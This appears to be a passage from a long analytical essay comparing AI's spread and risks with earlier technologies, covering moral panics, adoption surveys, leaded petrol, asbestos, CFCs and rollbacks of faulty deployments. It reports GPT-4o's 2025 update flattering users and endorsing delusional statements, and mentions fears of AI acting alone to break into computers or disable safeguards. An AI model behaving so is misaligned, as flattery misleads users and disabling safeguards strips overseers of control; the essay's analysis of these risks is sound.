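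Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by January 2026. That figure is a poor measure of how many children stayed off the platforms, since they can open new accounts or borrow someone else's, and it doesn't measure whether they became happier. By early December 2026, the law had been in force for just under a year. Because it took effect everywhere in Australia on the same day, researchers also lack the comparison between cities that was so useful in studying television.

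### AI companions

AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners, are the newest medium to cause this kind of alarm. In "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (November 2026), 404 Media reported on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

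This correlation has the same weakness as the early research on social media. Chatbots may make people lonely, lonely people may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both. A single survey can't show which explanation is right. A better study would randomly assign some people to use a companion for several months and others not to, or follow the same people over time, starting before they use one.

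Gallup also found that about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong friendship in person. Even if the other 7 percent or so all used AI companions, roughly four fifths of companion users would still have had such a friend. The survey therefore doesn't fit the claim that a generation has replaced its friends with software. It can't rule out serious harm to a small group, and the episodes of "AI psychosis" suggest that an average might hide such harm.

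### From earlier alarms to this one

We can't judge how much to trust the next alarm about technology from a list of past false alarms, because the list leaves out the alarms that were right. If a historian lists 16 false alarms and there were also 4 true ones, one alarm in five was right, but if there were 16 true ones, half were.

Outside the media, it is easy to find warnings that proved correct. Scientists warned early about leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and a review of 88 alleged false alarms in health and the environment judged only four to be false alarms. Radio has also done terrible harm. The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that one Rwandan station's broadcasts caused about a tenth of the participation in the 1994 genocide. People had good reason to fear radio, although critics such as Preston worried instead about the effect of crime dramas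 on children.

A low rate of true alarms also does not always justify ignoring them. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance that the alarm is true exceeds C/L. That threshold is 20 percent for a precaution that costs a fifth of the possible loss and 1 percent for one that costs a hundredth. Wertham's alarm failed this test because the evidence was poor and the restrictions were burdensome. The same record of false alarms could justify leaving comics alone but taking inexpensive precautions against a much larger danger.

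Defenders of the incrementalist view reasonably answer that this formula can justify almost anything if alarmed people can make up the size of L. The history of media scares is a reason to demand evidence before governments restrict a technology. Wertham's readers trusted a doctor whose case notes nobody else could check. If senators had insisted on seeing his data or asked for a comparison group, they might have spared the comics industry. *Social media and moral panics* argues that social media make panics more likely, so the amount of public concern about AI is a poor measure of the danger.

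This is a modest and sensible use of the precedent. It doesn't assume that alarm about AI is false, and it applies equally to reassurance from companies that sell AI. But it works best when evidence can arrive before the damage is severe or permanent. If a harm could be sudden and irreversible, governments that wait to see it will act too late, so they have to decide what lesser evidence, such as a dangerous failure in a test, would be enough.

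Some media also spread quickly. The number of American radios grew about elevenfold between 1923 and 1932, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Society coped mainly because radio dramas did children little harm, and that does not show it could have corrected a serious fault in time. If Haidt is right about social media, the correction has been slow. Instagram appeared in October 2010, and Australia's restriction took effect fifteen years later, after a cohort had already grown up with the app.

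A family that disliked comics could easily reverse course by throwing them away. Leaving social media is harder because other people stay. In one experiment, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 on average to give up TikTok for four weeks while their classmates kept it. They would have paid about $28 to have everyone give it up, themselves included. Many were using a product they would have preferred not to exist. AI companions may create a different kind of attachment. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users who had grown fond of it protested, and the company restored it within days.

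The comparison with media fears is weakest for agentic failure. Parents and doctors feared what novels, comics and television would do to the morals and minds of the people who used them. Some people fear AI companions for the same reason, and the precedent is relevant to that fear. Others fear that an AI system will act on its own, such as by breaking into a computer or disabling a safeguard, which can hurt people who have never used it. Comic books could not take such actions, so Wertham's mistakes about comics have no bearing on that fear.

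Social media recommendation software is a slightly closer analogy to AI, because it selects posts likely to hold a user's attention and can promote angry or false material that its developers never meant to favour. However, it still works within the app, towards a target that the company set and engineers can change.

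## How fast AI is spreading, set against earlier technologies

Surveys now measure how many people use AI and how much of their working time they spend using it, so incrementalists no longer have to infer how fast it is spreading from the history of electricity or the internet. Earlier technologies still help in judging whether those figures are high or low.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, and adopted newer technologies after a shorter delay. It covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Two later studies covered more technologies and found similar averages. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Martí Mestieri, 2022) found 42 years for 25 technologies, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's *How do new technologies diffuse* found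 41 years for 31.

The average of more than forty years supports the incrementalists less than it seems to, because it measures the delay before a technology reaches a country, and many of the countries were poor. Comin and Mestieri separate this delay, the adoption lag, from the intensity with which a country uses the technology once it arrives. The dispute about AI is almost entirely about intensity. The lag fell from more than a century for steamships to less than ten years for the internet. For a chatbot it is close to zero in most countries, since anyone with a phone and a connection can open the same website on the day it launches. Intensity can stay low long after that. The 31-technology study found that developing economies use technologies only about half as intensively as advanced ones.

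### Surveys of people and businesses

Much of the evidence on AI use comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 every few months since August 2024. In the first survey, described in the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, 39.4 percent of people used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and 10.6 percent had used it every day in the previous week. ChatGPT was then less than two years old. Only 20 percent of adults used a personal computer three years after IBM launched its first one in 1981. But the economists estimated that AI assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours.

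By May 2026, 62 percent of adults used generative AI and 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). The current version of the series puts adult use in August 2024 at 45 percent instead of the original 39.4 percent, which makes the increase since then 17 percentage points instead of about 23.

In late 2024, workers used AI for an estimated 4.1 percent of work hours. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that the share had reached 6.3 percent by spring 2026, when AI was saving workers 2.2 percent of their hours. Workers estimate these savings themselves, so the figures are approximate. If they turned every saved hour into extra output, labour productivity would be about 2 percent higher than without AI, or roughly 0.6 percent for each year since ChatGPT appeared. That annual gain would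 be less than half of the acceleration in productivity growth that followed 1995.

Other surveys show a similar level of use at work. Gallup found that half of American employees used AI at work in early 2026, according to Stockton's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*. The trend is less certain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* compares three surveys, two of which show work use still rising and one of which shows a recent fall.

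Surveys of businesses produce much lower figures. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said yes, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). For the two weeks to 1 November 2026, the figure was 25.0 percent, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to a tabulation in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

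Those figures don't form a single trend, because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025 from asking only about "producing goods or services" to asking about any business function. In October 2026 it changed the question again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The result barely moved after the second change, from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, so most firms probably understood what the bureau meant.

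The Census figure counts every firm equally, whatever its size. Suppose nine shops employ ten people each and one company employs 910. If only the company uses AI, 10 percent of firms have adopted it, but 91 percent of workers have an employer that has. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, thinks this explains much of the disagreement between surveys from late 2025, which put adoption at 18 percent of firms, 41 percent of workers, and 78 percent of the labour force when counting everyone whose employer uses AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of workers. By October 2026, about 41 percent of those large firms used AI.

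Payment records suggest still wider adoption. More than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). However, Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that these records cover customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, and that a payment does not show that anybody uses the product. The Census survey is the better guide to American business as a whole.

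More than a billion people worldwide used AI by late 2026, according to a rough count that includes people who open a chatbot only occasionally. The internet reached a billion users in about 2005, ten years after private companies took over the American network.

### AI beside the computer and the internet

The comparison below measures each technology's spread from the product or event that brought it to the mass market. The figures for computers and the internet come from US government surveys.

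| | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | IBM PC, 1981 | NSF closes its network, 1995 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
| Users | 20% of adults after 3 years | About a third of people after 3½ years | 62% of adults aged 18–64 after 3½ years |
| Workers who use it on the job | 25% after 3 years, 47% after 12 | About 40% after 8 years | 45% after 3½ years |
| Share of work hours | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 6.3% after 3½ years |
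| Share of businesses | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | 25% after 4 years |

Computers took about twelve years to reach the share of workers that AI reached in three and a half. The twelve-year figure overstates how fast personal computers spread, because the surveys also counted people who used terminals connected to mainframes, which some offices had owned long before 1981.

The starting points are open to argument. Apple was selling personal computers in 1977, and OpenAI was selling access to a large language model in 2020. Even if AI's spread is measured from 2020, it reached workers about twice as fast as the computer did.

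The likely reason AI has spread faster than the personal computer did is that people already had the equipment to use it. IBM's first personal computer cost more than $1,500, and an employer who bought one also had to find software for it and someone who could operate it. By contrast, a worker can try a chatbot for free during a lunch break.

### Why access is not the same as use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI's spread with that of earlier technologies by counting users. They note that most people who used generative AI in August 2024 used it infrequently, so labour productivity rose by only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Counting users also ignores how much harder it was to buy a computer than it is to open a website. A company can release software to everyone at once, but people still take time to work it into their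 habits. By some measures, they argue, generative AI may have spread much more slowly than the personal computer.

AI and computer use are hard to compare by hours without figures for the early 1980s, but a rough calculation shows that they could be close. If the quarter of workers who used a computer in 1984 spent two hours of an eight-hour day on it, computers were involved in about 6 percent of work hours. That would match AI's share in 2026, even though AI is far ahead of the computer by users.

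Newer surveys also support Narayanan and Kapoor. Bick and his colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI. But when they asked about particular tasks, such as preparing research reports, most of the people who do a task used AI for it in fewer than 3 percent of cases. According to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24 percent of those who use AI at work had used it every day in the previous week, and 30 percent had not used it at all.

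Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of the executives' firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

Shallow use can still deepen quickly. If AI's share of work hours keeps growing as it did from late 2024 to spring 2026, it will double about every two and a half years. Electricity took some sixteen years to provide nearly 5 percent of factory power, and its share then took about four years to double in the 1900s. AI's share of work hours passed that 5 percent level within about three years. The comparison is loose because one share measures horsepower and the other measures working hours, but it suggests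 that AI is becoming part of ordinary work faster than electricity did, though not ten times faster.

At that rate, AI would assist 25% of work hours by about 2031 and 50% by about 2034. Six quarters of data are a weak basis for a forecast, and growth normally slows as a technology runs out of easy uses. Growth could also speed up as models improve. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that many recent users have yet to find most of what it can do for them. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the number of users exaggerates AI's importance at work. Their forecast that AI will take decades to spread could still be right, but only if growth in AI-assisted hours slows.

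### The boldest adopters

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters determine the speed of adoption. It criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for taking their examples from the most cautious adopters.

Epic's sepsis tool is the main example on both sides. A hospital director who wants to use such a tool has to consult colleagues, pay the supplier, hire specialists to connect it to the hospital's systems and train the doctors. But a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask whether anything is missing without anyone's approval. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which adoption by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. The project believes individuals brought AI into these professions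 while their institutions were still deciding what to do.

It also rejects hours of use as a measure of importance, noting that the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Some observers suspected that a US official had used a chatbot to work out the tariff rates announced in April 2025. The government denied it, but such a conversation could affect the whole world economy while adding almost nothing to the hours counted in a survey of working time.

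There is good evidence that individuals adopted AI before their employers did. Early surveys found many people using it at work without permission, although Allen doubts that by late 2025 such use explained much of the gap between surveys. Managers, who have more freedom than most to choose how they work, adopted it especially quickly. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, Bick, Blandin and Deming show that the share of managers using it for their jobs rose from 50 to 72 percent in the year to spring 2026.

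The medical example is weaker than it looks, because occasionally asking a chatbot a question is very different from relying on it. Bick and his colleagues found that people use AI to prescribe treatments much less than its abilities would suggest. Only 17 percent of medical secretaries used it at work, compared with the 61 percent predicted from their tasks. The economists point to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, which Narayanan and Kapoor also expect to slow AI's adoption in high-stakes work.

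The boldest users determine how soon some effects of AI appear, but not all of them. If one law firm uses AI recklessly, its own clients suffer first, and other firms can learn from the result. In such cases the average firm matters most, as it did for the economic effects of electricity. But if one user's mistake can harm people who never chose to use AI, the boldest user determines when the danger begins, even if most people hardly use it.

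The AI Futures Project also disputes the claim that the feedback loop between developers and users must be slow. Self-driving cars needed two decades of trial and error, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The group concludes that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, and that this could change. If future systems learned as efficiently as people, the loop would be much shorter.

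This is a good reply about learning to drive, but companies must also prove that the car is safe. Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 100 million miles they drive. However quickly the software learned, a fleet therefore needs to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its record can show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. Better learning would remove only some of the delay in dangerous uses of AI.

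### AI inside the AI companies

The AI Futures Project considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters of AI. It concedes that factories face more obstacles, since they may need robots and new equipment. But it says AI companies face very few, because little regulation applies to their internal work, their staff are expert users, and they can use a new model before anyone else. If AI speeds up AI research, these companies will also have better models sooner.

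Anthropic's experience supports the claim that AI is spreading quickly. In September 2026 its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code, according to the stock-market filing described in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). In a post that month, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate deserves some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but even half that increase would be very fast for six months.

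Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails.

At Anthropic, rapid adoption of AI has raised code output far more than it has sped up model improvement. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

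Outsiders cannot fully check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

AI could write so much code and still only double the speed of research if coding takes up half of research time. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, people would still need the other half to choose experiments, run them and interpret the results. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because the obstacles they describe exist even in a company that adopts AI as fast as it can. But each further step in automation has a larger effect than the one before. Research becomes four times as fast if AI takes over three quarters of the work, and ten times as fast if it takes over nine tenths.

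Narayanan and Kapoor and the AI Futures Project both expect the automation of AI development to increase gradually, without a sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI development already relies heavily on AI. The AI Futures Project replies that the slopes of Mount Everest are gradual too, but nobody would want to ski down them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects come through deployment, which is true of most economic benefits. But an AI company that has Claude do most of its programming has already deployed it, and mistakes there can end up in the next model. Feedback between developers and users was slow for electricity and computers partly because the two groups worked for different organisations. Inside an AI company they are often the same people, so the mechanism Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is much weaker there.

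### Capability has grown faster than use

Anyone who judged the spread of AI by tests of its abilities would badly overestimate it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The best models had time horizons of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

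Time horizons have thus been doubling about eight times as fast as the share of work hours that AI assists. The two need not grow at the same rate, because a model that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to a business. Time horizons are also based on a 50% success rate, and an employer may need a model to succeed far more often.

METR's longest time horizons come from tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kapoor welcomed the broader evaluation and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended work. He and Narayanan had made a similar point about the bar exam, on which GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of test takers. The exam tests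 knowledge of the law, which language models have in abundance, but shows little about whether they can prepare a good case for a client.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a more realistic test. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65 percent on average, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

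These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that benchmarks are a poor guide to useful work, but they don't show that people will wait to adopt AI until models meet Epoch's standard. People give work to junior colleagues who make mistakes, then correct the mistakes, and many already do the same with AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a survey of 1,106 employed Americans in July 2026, found people delegating whole tasks to models that would have failed Epoch's test.

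### Which uses follow the slow precedents

AI spreads quickly where one person can start using it on existing equipment, without asking permission, and can tell whether the result is good. Writing, looking things up and programming fit this description, as do some less obvious jobs. Nearly half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI at work, about double what their tasks would suggest, probably for the planning and communication their jobs also involve. Electricity, the computer and the early internet all spread too slowly to be useful guides to this kind of use.

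The precedents are a better guide to uses of AI that require an organisation to change. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses the Census Bureau's business survey, 57 percent of the firms that have adopted AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Most of these firms have probably not reorganised around it yet. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity by only 1.4 percent over the next three years. They have money at stake and expect gradual change, but they may not foresee AI's effects, just as executives in 1984 might not have foreseen those of computers.

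AI is spreading even more slowly in physical work and in work where errors have serious consequences. Bick and his colleagues found no reported use of AI for driving trucks, assisting with medical procedures or collecting specimens from patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up best in these kinds of work, and survey data support the causes they give: safety, regulation and the difficulty of testing a system without exposing people to it.

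AI research is the clearest exception. Its consequences reach far beyond the companies that do it, yet it has almost none of the restraints that slow the spread of AI in hospitals. Across the American economy, if a fault in AI took five years to correct, the share of work hours exposed to it would grow about fourfold at the present rate. By contrast, Anthropic estimates that the share of its own research led by Claude grew more than 26-fold in six months.

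## Whether mistakes can be undone, in past technologies and in AI

The damage from a fast-spreading fault depends partly on whether people can still undo it once they notice it. The standard account of why they often can't is the dilemma that David Collingridge of Aston University described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that change has become "expensive, difficult, and time-consuming" (quoted in Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies*).

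A technology's effects are hard to know early on. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people deploy it widely and fit it into their work. Later, the technology is hard to change because other equipment, jobs and rules have come to depend on it and would have to change too. This is why Japan's electrical frequencies and the internet's addresses became so hard to change.

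Collingridge wanted people to prefer options whose errors they could find early and correct easily, because he agreed with the philosopher Karl Popper that any decision may turn out to be wrong. He did not advise people to ban new technologies or to try harder to predict them. On his view, several small power stations may be a better choice than one large one that takes ten years to build, even if the large one looks better in forecasts. Incrementalists share his distrust of prediction, but his advice can also justify restrictions at the start, because the option that looks best on present evidence may be the hardest to give up.

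### Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs

Incrementalists seldom cite leaded petrol, asbestos or chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. All three did grave harm and governments eventually acted against them, so they are useful cases for judging how long correction takes when the stakes are high.

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In October 1922, before the fuel went on sale, William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned that lead dust would collect along busy streets. Workers who made the additive soon began to hallucinate and die. Five died at a New Jersey refinery in October 1924. The producers suspended sales in 1925 while a government committee investigated. After about seven months the committee found no good grounds for a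 ban and recommended further research. For the next four decades most of that research came from Robert Kehoe, an industry-paid scientist who thought ordinary exposure was harmless.

Effective action in the United States began in 1975, when most new cars started to need unleaded petrol. Regulators had required filling stations to sell it mainly because lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that carmakers were fitting to reduce smog. A separate rule cut the lead in other petrol to protect health. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990.

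People could therefore end the exposure within about fifteen years, but they could not undo the damage, because lead permanently harms a child's developing brain. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and his colleagues linked lead in children's teeth to lower scores on intelligence tests. Michael McFarland, Matthew Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or two to three points per person. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

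The delay was even longer with asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its dust was injuring workers. In 1930 two government investigators published a study of 363 asbestos workers, about a quarter of whom had scarred lungs. The government introduced rules on dust the next year, but they covered only certain factory work and did not protect builders and shipyard workers who cut or sprayed asbestos. British asbestos imports grew several-fold before they peaked in the early 1970s. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999.

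The 1931 asbestos rules were the kind of moderate remedy incrementalists recommend, and they probably made things worse because they made it seem that the problem had been dealt with. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. More than 2,000 people in Britain still die of it every year, and edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports hundreds of thousands of deaths overall. Asbestos remains in many schools and houses, where careless removal can release the fibres.

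Midgley also invented CFCs, in 1928. Unlike earlier refrigerator gases, they were neither poisonous nor flammable, and for more than forty years nobody suspected them of serious harm. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a warning, based on their calculations, that CFCs would drift high into the atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978.

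In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole was opening in the ozone above Antarctica each spring. Two years later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production by the end of the century. They tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996. Because CFCs stay in the air for decades, scientists don't expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level until about 2066.

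| | First credible warning | Evidence of lasting damage | Effective action | Years from warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922 | 1979 | 1975 | 53 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898 | 1930 | 1999 | 101 |
| CFCs, worldwide | 1974 | 1985 | 1987 | 13 |

CFCs count in favour of gradual adaptation, while asbestos and, mostly, leaded petrol count against it. Exposure to leaded petrol ended quickly, but only after half a century of inaction, and the harm was permanent.

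These cases don't fit Collingridge's dilemma neatly. Officials had warned about lead and asbestos early on, so ignorance was not the main obstacle to correcting either. Ignorance was the main obstacle with CFCs, yet governments corrected those fastest. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, could expect to profit from substitutes. But having few producers is not enough for a fast correction. One American company, Ethyl, sold nearly all the lead additive for two decades. It had no substitute it wanted to sell, and it paid for much of the research on whether its product was safe.

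Incrementalists can fairly claim the Montreal Protocol as a success for step-by-step policy, because governments began with a partial cut and went further as the evidence and substitutes improved. But the policy ended in a worldwide ban on a useful product and used trade limits to pressure countries that stayed out, which is very different from relying on resilience. Governments also signed the protocol two weeks before scientists announced the aircraft measurements that firmly linked the ozone hole to chlorine.

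They were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that manufacturers could have based these chemicals on bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. He thought the world would then have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists were prepared to explain it.

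### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Three disasters are a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that came true. Critics of precaution have listed cases of the opposite mistake, in which governments acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) checked how many of these cases were in fact false alarms.

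For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and articles. For each case they consulted reviews by international bodies first, then reviews by national agencies, and then individual studies. They called an alarm false only if regulators had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist. They took "high confidence" to mean a probability of at least 67 percent.

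Only four cases qualified. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a leaf disease to ruin much of the harvest again. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. American regulators were slow to let food companies kill germs with radiation. In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

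About a third of the 88 alarms concerned real dangers, such as acid rain. The evidence on another third, including mobile phones, was still unsettled. In the remaining cases, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several dangers, or the remedy carried its own risk.

A response to a threat can be reasonable even if the threat turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976, swine flu made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to making vaccines, and about 40 million Americans got one before the programme ended. Some people died from side effects. But the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the country $3.9 billion. If a vaccine could prevent half of such a loss, it would have been worth $135 million as long as the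 chance of an epidemic was above about 7 percent. This calculation leaves out the side effects and the cost of giving the injections.

A government adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until an epidemic appeared, which would have let the government decide later whether to vaccinate people. Senior officials thought distributing it would take too long once an epidemic began. Collingridge would probably have liked the adviser's plan, but a reversible option is useful only if people can act on new information in time.

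The study counted 4 false alarms in 88 cases, or about 5 percent, but this does not show how often warnings in general are false, because the cases came from people who were looking for false alarms, not from a random sample. If half of the unsettled cases prove harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to about 19, or 22 percent. The study's definition also leaves out false alarms that did harm without any action by regulators. The false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism does not count, although it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. The scare over comics would not count either, because publishers censored themselves.

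Some of the classifications are debatable too. Hansen and his colleagues did not count the fear of nuclear power as a false alarm, partly because high costs also explained why American utilities stopped ordering reactors, and partly because of nuclear waste. Someone who thinks the fear kept coal stations running for decades might call it the most harmful false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected more generally that Hansen and his colleagues had treated some highly uncertain dangers as real, for example by taking regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values.

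Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced". That is more than their evidence supports. Their chapter appeared in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which mostly covers warnings that governments ignored. A safer conclusion is that many popular examples of over-regulation turn out to be wrong when somebody checks them.

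They also suggest that governments can catch a mistaken restriction quickly. That was true of swine flu, but the saccharin label lasted until 2000. Even so, Congress could remove the label by passing a law, unlike the asbestos fibres in workers' lungs.

### Models and services that companies can switch off

How easily people can undo a mistake with AI depends heavily on how the developer deployed it. Most people use hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, so the developer can replace a faulty version for all users of it at once.

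OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case of this. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It also endorsed harmful and delusional statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

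The whole correction took about five days, compared with 13 years for CFCs and far longer for lead and asbestos. No earlier technology in this comparison had a fix that its maker could deliver to every user in a day.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, and the reasons the tests failed matter to the incrementalist argument. The model did well on the automated tests, but none of them measured flattery. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because the other results were positive. OpenAI had also begun to reward the model in training for responses that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

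A small trial helps only if somebody measures the right thing. In OpenAI's trial, unlike the one in the two-period example, a fault looked like an improvement because the fault was pleasing people too much.

The fault was easy to see once everyone had the update. OpenAI also had an earlier version that worked well, so users lost very little when the company restored it. But restoring it could not undo anything people had already done on the model's advice. If a new version gave slightly worse medical advice, people might not notice for months, which would delay the return to the old version.

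Companies can also pause AI that controls machines. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless taxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), and there had been a separate incident involving highway patrol vehicles. The order applied only to California, despite that headline, but Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. The cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

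Stopping Waymo's freeway rides was much easier than fixing the cars. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, but almost six months later its cars were still driving into work zones. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt of the year. The restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem.

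California could act quickly because driverless taxis need a state permit, and officials can change the permit's terms. Passengers also had other ways to travel. Most uses of AI need no permit, so when a chatbot or programming tool causes harm, the company that sells it usually decides whether to withdraw it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer then permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, as explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models.

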